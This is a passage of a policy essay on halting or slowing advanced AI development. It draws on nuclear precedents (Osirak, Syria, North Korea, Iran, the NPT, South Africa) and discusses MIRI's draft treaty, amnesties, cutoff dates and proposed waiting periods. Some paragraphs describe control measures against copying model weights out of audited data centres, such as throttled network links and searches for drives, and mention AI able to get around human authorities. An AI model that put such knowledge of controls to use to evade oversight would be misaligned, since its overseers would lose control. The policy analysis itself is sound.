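| North Korea, 2003–2006 | Spent fuel in hand with enough plutonium for several bombs | Other states negotiated and applied sanctions | North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006 |
| Iran, 2025–2026 | 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | Iran lost most of its known enrichment capacity, but inspectors lost track of the uranium |

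Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor in June 1981. Menachem Begin's government wanted to act before the reactor was running, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft could have reached the reactor just as easily a year later, so the deadline came from what Israel was willing to do.

The strike destroyed the reactor, but it may have made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no firm plan to build one before 1981. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would probably have noticed an attempt. After the attack, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors missed until 1991. Defenders of the strike reply that Iraq still had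 no bomb by then, and that a working reactor might have given it one sooner. Nobody can settle what Iraq would have done without the strike, but the strike certainly led it to replace a visible project with a hidden one. An attack on a declared AI data centre could have the same effect, although the secret successor would need chips, which would be harder to make at home than Iraq's enrichment equipment was.

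Syria is the clearest success. According to American intelligence, it began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in about March 2007 and destroyed the reactor that September. Detection took roughly six years and the response six months. The United States had declined to bomb the site, partly because its intelligence agencies had little confidence that Syria had a wider weapons programme. Israel's silence afterwards made it easier for Syria to deny that the reactor had existed and to avoid retaliating. Circumstances favoured Israel because the project had a single building, depended on a foreign supplier, and belonged to a state too weak to risk a war.

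North Korea had no such weakness. It expelled inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day, because 89 days had passed before it suspended an earlier withdrawal in 1993. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, but a government that wanted to leave sooner could presumably find an excuse to shorten that too.

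North Korea's first nuclear test came 45 months after the announcement. Other countries knew what it was doing and had far more than nine months to respond. The United States had considered bombing the main nuclear site in 1994, but American commanders expected enormous casualties in South Korea, because Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery. North Korea was therefore well protected before it had a bomb. MIRI calls North Korea a good example of how the world can treat a country that defies such a norm, because most countries imposed crippling sanctions. But the UN's main nuclear sanctions came after the test, and North Korea has since built dozens of warheads. North Korea's case is the strongest historical evidence for premise 5.

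### Iran since June 2025

Iran's case is a test of the zone of immunity. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined and dropped 12 of its heaviest penetrating bombs on Fordow. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the enrichment sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. The damage was certainly severe, so Fordow was not immune to the United States, more than 13 years after Barak's warning.

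The uranium has been a bigger problem than the buildings. Before the war, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that, according to the head of the IAEA, this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them. Inspectors could visit undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. When European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions in September 2025, Iran stopped implementing an agreement to restore inspections.

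By February 2026 the IAEA could no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored enriched material, but Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026) reports that without access the agency could not confirm the purpose of similar activity at other enrichment sites. Talks in Geneva that month ended without a deal. The United States and Israel then attacked again, naming the destruction of the nuclear programme as a main objective. Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?* describes an IAEA report issued after those strikes, in which the agency still could not account for the material.

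Inspectors have also lost track of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that month that Iran restore access. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were meanwhile debating whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

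Seventeen months after the first strikes, Iran was not known to have a bomb. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants and probably delayed any bomb. But they also made the programme harder to see, so any further attempt would take longer to detect. If Iran resumed in secret, it could start with uranium already enriched to near weapons grade.

The closest equivalent of that uranium in an AI project would be the model's weights. An attacker might destroy the data centre but leave a nearly finished model on a drive elsewhere, along with any chips the owner had moved in time. Inspectors would then have lost their cameras, their records and probably the owner's cooperation. If others intervene earlier, the surviving weights will be less valuable.

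None of the three countries that suffered these attacks had nuclear weapons, and none could harm its attackers as badly as North Korea could harm Seoul. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States could stop China's AI projects by force, or whether China could stop America's.

### States and groups outside the agreement

Most countries that might stay outside an AI agreement are much weaker than China or the United States. Their main difficulty would be getting chips. MIRI thinks that if the United States, China and their close allies acted together, nobody else could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. The coalition could also stop outsiders from renting its chips. An outsider might compensate with better algorithms, but MIRI expects this to take many years if the outsider has little computing power.

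Even a handful of leading researchers could speed up a small programme by joining it, so MIRI would threaten researchers with arrest if they did forbidden research abroad. It would also reward countries that joined the coalition with access to its computing power and help with the costs of monitoring, and ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. This pressure should work well on countries that depend on trade with the coalition, including most of those that own many chips.

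A small state with no nuclear weapons would probably not deter an attack on its data centres, unless a powerful ally protected it. The coalition might still hesitate because of the civilian deaths or the precedent an attack would set. But if it didn't enforce the ban in small states, companies could move there to escape it, so the coalition would have strong reasons to act on the first violation.

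Private groups are more of a problem for detection than for deterrence. A commenter replying to MIRI argued that drug cartels have plenty of money, already use unusual technology and weapons, and have survived decades of efforts to defeat them. The commenter added that some AI researchers might join cartels if legal work disappeared, and thought governments might even have to recognise cartels as parties to the agreement. MIRI's side answered that lack of know-how would be a serious obstacle for cartels, and that governments would try to keep chips from them and stop them recruiting, as they do with terrorist groups.

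A large cartel could probably afford 10,000 H100s, which cost a little over $300 million. Cartels survive partly because they can replace a drug laboratory quickly and cheaply after a raid, but they couldn't replace 10,000 chips so easily if the coalition controlled the supply. If the local government agreed to a raid, soldiers could seize the chips without starting a war. If the government was too frightened or corrupt to agree, the coalition would have to decide whether to send its own forces, though doing so would not risk a nuclear exchange.

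## Bringing existing projects under a new rule

The argument that a ban would come too late depends on the premise that governments must find existing projects and force them to stop. The main reply is that many owners might agree to follow the rule. Nobody would then have to search for their projects or attack them, so detection and response times would not matter for those projects. A rule can offer owners exemption, conversion, compensation, dismantling or a mixture of these.

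Exemption lets owners keep what they had before a certain date. It is inexpensive and easy to negotiate, but it leaves the existing danger in place and gives owners a lasting advantage over newcomers.

Conversion lets owners keep their buildings, equipment and staff if they use them for permitted work. The owners may later return to the banned work, or the permitted work may prove dangerous too. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But it let them convert some unfinished ships into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

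A government could compensate owners for what they lose. Buying the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 would have cost nearly $700 billion at that year's price of about $31,000 per H100, though used chips should be cheaper. If owners expect a generous price, some may buy more chips to sell to the government.

Dismantling destroys the equipment and may also disperse the staff. It is the hardest option to reverse and the one owners like least. Governments can dismantle some facilities and convert others. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 plants that had made chemical weapons, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses.

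### Who gives up what first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or control every dangerous part of the nuclear industry, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Under the plan, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and dispose of its stock of about nine, but only once the authority was working.

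The Soviet Union had started its own bomb project during the war. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and work out the controls separately. He also insisted on keeping the veto.

The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners and give up its project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anybody could check that the Soviet project had stopped. If the agreement had collapsed halfway, the country that moved first would have been worse off than if it had never signed.

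The commission approved the American plan at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor a few days earlier. They tested a bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech.

A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and President Truman told Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm. Still, a dispute over the order of steps would be hard to avoid whenever one side has finished its project while the other is just starting.

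### The treaty's 1967 date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided this problem by exempting the countries that already had the bomb. It opened for signature in July 1968 and recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament but accepted no deadline. Every other country could join only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

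Since the date was already 18 months in the past, no country could qualify by rushing to explode a device. The criterion was also easy to apply, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and governments knew who had set one off. If the negotiators had chosen 1 January 1975, India, which tested a device in May 1974, would have qualified, and other countries would have had more than six years to do the same.

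But the date made no provision for countries that were partway to building a bomb. Israel probably assembled its first bombs around 1967 and has never openly tested one. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. None of the three has joined the treaty, since each would have to disarm first, and India has long objected that the treaty permanently divides the world into haves and have-nots.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of MIRI's draft that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people generally credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, but that India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea acquired the bomb anyway. Four exceptions in more than fifty years is a good record for nuclear weapons, but it would be a poor one for superintelligence if a single exception could be catastrophic.

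### South Africa

South Africa gave up weapons that it had already finished. It had built six atomic bombs and part of a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ended the programme. Staff took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the designs. In July 1991 South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a country without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first revealed publicly in March 1993 that the bombs had existed.

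By 1989 the bombs had lost most of their purpose. South Africa had built them largely out of fear of a Soviet-backed attack, but Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola and Soviet power was fading. The government also wanted to end the country's isolation, and some observers suspect that it didn't want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. It had already decided to disarm when it joined the treaty, and joining gave it a way to prove that it had done so.

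The inspectors had to check a programme that no longer existed. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much highly enriched uranium it should have produced, and compared this with the amount South Africa had declared. After de Klerk's announcement they also studied the records of the dismantling, examined leftover weapon parts, interviewed former staff, and supervised the disabling of two test shafts. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back.

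Inspectors could try a similar calculation with chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, 10,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a company's records accounted for only 10²⁶, the missing operations would be enough for about 30 training runs at the limit in MIRI's draft. The company might reply that its chips had been idle, and inspectors would need electricity records to check. Unlike South Africa's uranium, models can be copied, so even a perfect match wouldn't show whether the company had kept a copy.

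South Africa's motives also make it a discouraging precedent, because it gave up weapons it no longer had much use for. A government or company that expects superintelligence to bring it enormous power would want much more in return.

### Models already on the European market

The European Union's AI Act gives providers of existing general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, two extra years to comply, but no permanent exemption. Providers' duties include documenting their models and assessing the risks of the most powerful ones. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Under Article 111, providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

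The EU amended Article 111 in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The amended text, in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps the 2027 deadline for models and changes the rules only for other kinds of AI. Providers whose systems generated text, images, audio or video before 2 August 2026 received an extra four months, until 2 December, to start marking the output as artificial. The law firm Cobalt adds that nobody has to mark content that was in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends doing so where possible.

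High-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or education, get a much more generous exemption. A system already on the market when the rules take effect has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postponed the rules for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The exemption depends on the same date, so companies also gained 16 more months to put exempt systems on the market.

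A company may need to sell only one unit in that time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if one unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market before the date, later units of the same type can benefit too. A company could sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling identical copies for years.

The Act is much stricter about the practices it bans outright, such as social scoring. High-risk systems already on the market had to comply with the original bans from February 2025, the same date as all other systems. A rule against superintelligence would be more like these bans than like paperwork duties, so the lenient parts of Article 111 are a weak precedent for letting a dangerous project continue.

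### Existing models, chips and companies in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft agreement would exempt models that already existed when it took effect, but would limit further training on them to 10²³ FLOP. A government that discovered a training run above the agreement's limits would have to report and halt it, and the run could resume only with permission.

These provisions would freeze a half-finished project. Suppose a company is halfway through a year-long run of 10²⁷ FLOP when the agreement takes effect. At the same pace, it would use up its allowance for further training in less than an hour. It could still use the half-trained model, which might already be quite capable.

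Each country would have 120 days to find its chip clusters above the limit, register them and bring them into monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were under the same owners. Owners of small clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, so nobody could report a chip as scrapped and keep it. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site was being used for, its owner would have to switch it off.

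Scher and colleagues also consider requiring the largest data centres to be declared within 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents in the following 30. This would suit a new inspectorate with few staff, but it would give owners of smaller sites longer to hide them.

Companies could keep selling access to existing models and selling AI built for particular purposes, while American and Chinese auditors worked inside companies that used to do AI research. If the American government had to seize chips, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay for them. But that payment would not cover the profits investors expect from models nobody would be allowed to build. The drafters accept that industry and financial markets would suffer.

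The draft would create its own haves and have-nots, since a country without a model above the limit could not train one. The inequality would be milder than in the nuclear treaty, because anyone can download many of the exempt models. Countries would also have a strong reason to join, because the draft allows only members to own large numbers of AI chips.

### Existing companies under Plan A

Companies would give up less under Plan A than under a halt, so they would probably resist it less. *Introducing Plan A* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek among those that would keep training models under the shared cap and selling their services from the jointly audited data centres, which it calls "whitesites". But they would also keep the staff and the growing stock of chips that make an open breakout dangerous.

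Auditors would also have to prevent anyone from taking models out. Guards would search people for portable drives, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. A one-terabyte model would take 20 years to copy at about 13 kilobits a second, which is slower than a home modem of the late 1990s. That speed allows a few hundred words of text a second, far too little for a service with millions of users. Sites that served the public would therefore need faster connections and a way to detect a model being copied out in small pieces.

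Both plans avoid part of the dispute that sank the Baruch Plan, because the United States and China would open their sites on the same timetable. But the two countries would still have different things to lose. The MIRI drafters concede that their agreement gives up America's technological lead, while Alexander thinks China would welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. American leaders might therefore want to wait until their lead is larger before signing, and Chinese leaders might want to wait until they have caught up.

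### The rush to beat a deadline

A cut-off date announced in advance rewards anyone who can finish before it. When the naval conference opened in Washington in November 1921, the American proposal listed the Japanese battleship Mutsu among the unfinished ships to scrap. Japan had put the Mutsu into service less than three weeks earlier and insisted that it was complete. Japan kept the ship, and the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones to restore the balance.

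Suppose an AI developer needs six more months to finish a powerful model and has set aside the last two for safety tests. On 1 January its government announces a ban on such models but exempts any finished by a cut-off date.

| Cut-off date | Developer's likely response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Works at its normal pace | A tested, exempt model on 1 July |
| 1 May | Skips the safety tests | An untested, exempt model on 1 May |
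| 1 April | Skips the tests and adds chips | An untested, exempt model, if it can get the chips |
| 1 January | Stops, or continues in secret | No legal model |

To meet the April date, the developer would have to do four months' work in three. If speed grows with the square root of the number of chips, as Gan assumes, it would need almost 80 per cent more chips. A few months' notice may be worse than nine months', because it leads the developer to drop the tests and still leaves enough time to finish. Developers further behind might also take risks to catch up.

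Governments could prevent the rush by making the ban take effect on the day they announce it, as they often do with tax changes. A treaty takes months to negotiate, usually with some publicity, so its drafters would need a cutoff date in the past, such as the day the talks began. They could also agree on a temporary freeze while they negotiated. Either way, they would have to define a finished model. The nuclear treaty could use an explosion as its test, but a developer can change a model every week and call any version final.

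A date in the past creates a different problem, because owners who would lose everything by declaring their project have no reason to declare it. This matters mainly for owners nobody has noticed, rather than for companies whose data centres everyone can see.

Suppose the developer in the example is such an owner and thinks the finished model would be worth $3 billion even if it had to use the model secretly. If searchers have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project in a year, they have about a 16 per cent chance in the six months it still needs. With a $5 billion penalty for getting caught, hiding is worth on average

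0.84 × $3 billion − 0.16 × $5 billion ≈ $1.7 billion.

The developer will hide the project if declaring it means losing it and receiving nothing. It will declare the project if the government offers more than $1.7 billion. To get the same result without paying, the government would have to raise the penalty above $15 billion. Few companies could pay that much, though the threat of prison might have a similar effect on their managers.

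A government could therefore use a past cutoff date for large, visible projects and offer better terms to people with hidden chips or unfinished models. The visible companies would complain that the government was paying others for their secrecy. Money would also do little to persuade a state that wanted superintelligence for its own security.

### Amnesties and rewards for disclosure

An amnesty forgives people who declare a violation by a certain date. It costs much less than compensation and suits owners whose main worry is punishment, such as a company that bought smuggled chips. The 120-day declaration period in MIRI's draft works partly like an amnesty, because owners who declare their chips in that time can keep them. A government can also forgive the people who trained a dangerous model, but it would still have to stop them from using it.

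After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia banned many semi-automatic guns and combined an amnesty with compensation for their owners. It collected more than 600,000 guns, but nobody could say what share had not been handed in because nobody knew how many there had been. For AI chips, inspectors could at least compare the declarations with the manufacturers' sales records.

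If governments keep offering amnesties, owners will learn to wait for the next one. Governments also have to decide whether an owner can still claim an amnesty after someone else has reported the project. If they allow this, owners can safely stay silent until someone reports them.

Since 1993 the US Justice Department has promised immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that reports it, if the company meets certain conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. A secret AI project might involve a chip dealer, a builder and a cloud company. If a ban on AI projects made the same offer, each would have to worry that another would confess first. The offer would work less well if they all answered to a government that wanted the project to continue.

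Governments can also reward employees who report a project. A reward is useful when the owner would never confess, but it only helps the government find the project sooner. The government still has to stop it, whereas an owner who accepts an amnesty can also hand over the chips and the model. Scher and colleagues warn that people may see cash rewards under a treaty as paying citizens to betray their own countries. Their draft treaty requires members to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, which may matter more than money to someone who reports a powerful state.

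States that admit to secret projects need protection too. In December 2003 Libya renounced its secret nuclear programme and let the United States and Britain remove the equipment, and Western governments lifted sanctions and restored relations. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, the leader who had made the deal. North Korea's government said that Libya's fate showed why it had been right to keep its own weapons. A government with a hidden AI project would have to trust other governments to keep their promises after it had handed over its chips.

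## Whether to act early or wait

A government can wait for better evidence before it restricts AI, but the projects it may have to stop will keep advancing. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a similar dilemma for technology in general. People can easily change a technology when it is new, but by the time they can see the harm it does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. When cars were new, he noted, a British royal commission thought their worst effect was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. Collingridge concluded that people should rely less on forecasts and prefer decisions they can easily correct.

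AI partly fits this pattern. A limit on training runs would have disrupted little in 2015, but few officials saw a need for one. Today millions of people use AI at work, and its developers have enormous investments to protect. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so a halt would now hurt its shareholders as well as its staff and customers.

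Superintelligence differs from the car, though, because people described its worst harm long before anyone could cause it. They disagree mainly about how likely that harm is. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Collingridge also assumed that people could correct a mistake late if they were willing to pay for it, but they couldn't correct an irreversible catastrophe. And limiting AI early is harder than his account suggests, because inspectors don't yet have the equipment to check compliance with an international rule.

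### How long a regime takes to build

Negotiation is the least predictable part. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START treaty on nuclear arms in 1991, according to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The final talks on the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water took less than two weeks, but they followed years of failed talks on a wider ban. Those negotiators could move quickly partly because each side could already detect such tests from a distance, an advantage an AI treaty would not have. An AI treaty would also need a new inspectorate, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on the IAEA, which was already more than ten years old.

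After signing, governments would have to locate the chips, for which MIRI's draft allows 120 days. They would also need monitoring equipment. Plan A estimates that this would take one to two years, and Harack and colleagues estimate at least a year and perhaps a few. Controls built into the chips themselves would take longer, because a new chip takes years to design and owners would keep using older chips without the controls.

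The total time depends on whether governments overlap these steps or take them one after another. Suppose negotiation starts in December 2026 and takes 18 months, developing the equipment takes 24, and locating the chips takes 4. If governments start on the equipment only after they sign, the regime will be ready in 46 months, in October 2030. If they develop it while they negotiate, the regime will be ready in 28 months, in April 2029.

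AI would change a lot in the meantime. The Institute for Progress reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in 28 months and about 95-fold in 46. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have more recently estimated doubling times closer to four months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, while a simple forecast by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is that AI will do over 99 per cent of the research tasks by 2032. If the companies' dates are right, even the faster regime would arrive too late.

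A domestic rule could start much sooner. The Institute for Progress thinks a government may be able to enforce one today by threatening legal action, without new technology. The long lead time applies to agreements between countries that don't trust each other.

### Halting now

MIRI's drafters considered advising governments to start with smaller steps that would let them shut down AI research later. They decided against it because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the only safe course is to stop well before the point where it might appear. The treaty on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would therefore forbid work that brings superintelligence materially closer.

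ControlAI, a nonprofit, campaigns for a narrower ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, its founder, Miotti, proposes banning superintelligence while letting other AI development continue, including for defence. He argues that merely slowing down does nothing about the threat of extinction. He would start with bilateral agreements and build a coalition of strong countries that ban superintelligence at home and use their control of chips to stop others from building it. In a second article, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot.

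A narrow ban is less disruptive but must distinguish superintelligence from AI that is merely very good. The British bill that ControlAI drafted defines the forbidden systems by their ability to neutralise or get around human authorities and so seriously damage national security. Nobody can test for that ability until somebody has built the system. The ban would therefore depend mostly on the bill's other provisions, which would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. Depending on how broadly officials interpret that word, the ban could come close to MIRI's halt or do very little.

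Early rules are often wrong, but that matters less when people can relax them. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. The feared outbreaks never came, and the government began loosening the guidelines within a few years. The field lost some time and then flourished. The case supports acting early when a pause is short and the people who decide when it ends want to resume the work. MIRI's halt could last for decades, and a mistake would do far more harm.

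### Waiting for a trigger

The Institute for Progress recommends that governments start building the means to slow AI research now, but use them only if the research passes a threshold of severe risk. In August 2026 it judged that automated research did not yet justify a slowdown. It wants officials to work out the thresholds and the response to each in advance. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, and having an industry consortium build a data centre where outsiders could verify every use.

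Fist and colleagues, who wrote the recommendations, think their preferred kind of slowdown will be impossible without such preparation. They propose five tests for any early measure. It should:

- address only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger turns out to be small;
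- avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage; and
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody could easily misuse.

They also fear that frightened politicians with no plan would pass bad laws. The November 2026 elections suggest this worry is reasonable. Communities across the United States voted on roughly 45 measures about data centres and passed about 33 that restricted them, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026). Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Such measures may push data centres elsewhere without making any AI project safer.

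A trigger works only if governments can notice that the threshold has been crossed and act before the danger arrives. Suppose the danger arrives 12 months after AI research crosses the threshold, and officials learn about it four months late. If they have prepared and can act in six months, they will have two months to spare. If they still have to build the regime, which takes 28 months, they will be 20 months late.

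Officials could easily notice too late. If a regulator had asked Anthropic how much of its AI research Claude led, the answer would have been almost none in February 2026 and a quarter in August. The Institute for Progress supports two bills in Congress that would help officials notice sooner. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports about internal models that can materially speed up AI research, and the FRONTIER Act would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents.

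There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first would concern whether people can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten.

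InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two weaknesses in perplexity scores. They are hard to compare between companies, and they miss the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore make a large advance in reasoning without appearing to approach a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

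Even people who agree on waiting for evidence may disagree about whether it has come. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many other advocates of safety had mainly sought policies that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls. He thought the evidence of AI's risks had since become "undeniable". Two months later, the Institute for Progress still considered the risks hard to evaluate. With a numerical threshold, people would at least have to agree in advance on how much evidence is enough, but companies and officials could still argue for raising the number as AI approached it.

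### Slowing down together

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier", about AI that automates AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing this work. The letter leaves open when to use those tools, so people who want to wait for a trigger before slowing down can support it too.

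Amodei went further in September. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside every company, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains why he doesn't want to stop. He thinks a halt is infeasible, would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and would sacrifice great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely if they go slowly enough.

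His most specific proposal is a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help build its successors. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the device that slows a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the wait matters more as research speeds up. If a company needs six months to produce each generation of models, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle to nine months at most, but if AI has cut the cycle to one month, the same wait lengthens it to four. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait to about six, however fast the research becomes. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days would allow as many as 26.

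The wait does not limit how much better each generation can be. Amodei would address this with a separate rule letting the government block a model's training or use when its safeguards are inadequate for its capabilities. That rule would face the same measurement problems as any other trigger.

In a close race, a side that holds back alone puts itself at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If only American companies had to wait 90 days with each generation of models, they could lose a six-month lead in two generations.

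Amodei wants to lengthen America's lead over China. He wants Congress to pass three bills that tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese customers from using data centres abroad. This would give American companies more time to be careful, but it would also put pressure on China, whose cooperation a joint slowdown requires. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". China might still agree to slow down if it feared the technology enough or wanted the controls lifted in return.

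Others think the plan is too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Whether slowing down is enough depends on what people do with the time. A five-year slowdown is as good as a ban if safety research can solve the problem in those five years, but it only postpones the catastrophe if the research would take thirty.

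### Leaving development alone

The Trump administration opposes most restraint. The president argues that strict rules could slow American progress and let China close the gap, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. In Executive Order 14409, he rejects what he calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, but includes some national security measures.

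Critics in industry distrust the regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, a cofounder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He adds that regulating a few rich companies lets them write the rules and shut out competitors. These objections are fair against a licensing system that gives officials wide discretion. They are weaker against a uniform rule such as a waiting period, which leaves officials less to decide and mainly burdens the largest companies.

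There is also respectable evidence that the danger is further away than supporters of a halt believe. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's independent tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities by August 2026, and that even fully automated research might only maintain the present rate of progress. If so, an early halt would give up years of medical and economic benefits to avoid an intelligence explosion that was not about to happen.

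The argument from competition with China is strongest against one country stopping alone and much weaker against a slowdown that China also accepts. A lead over China also doesn't prevent an American company from losing control of its own system. A government that prepares nothing can't change course quickly. If clear evidence of danger appeared in 2028, it would only then begin the 28 or 46 months of work.

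*An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) argues that a pause probably won't come because no company or country can risk stopping first. August, who audits AI systems for a living, still wants more oversight, and proposes that companies register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. These measures wouldn't slow anyone down, but they would give governments earlier notice if they later decided to act.

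### Political will and the life of an agreement

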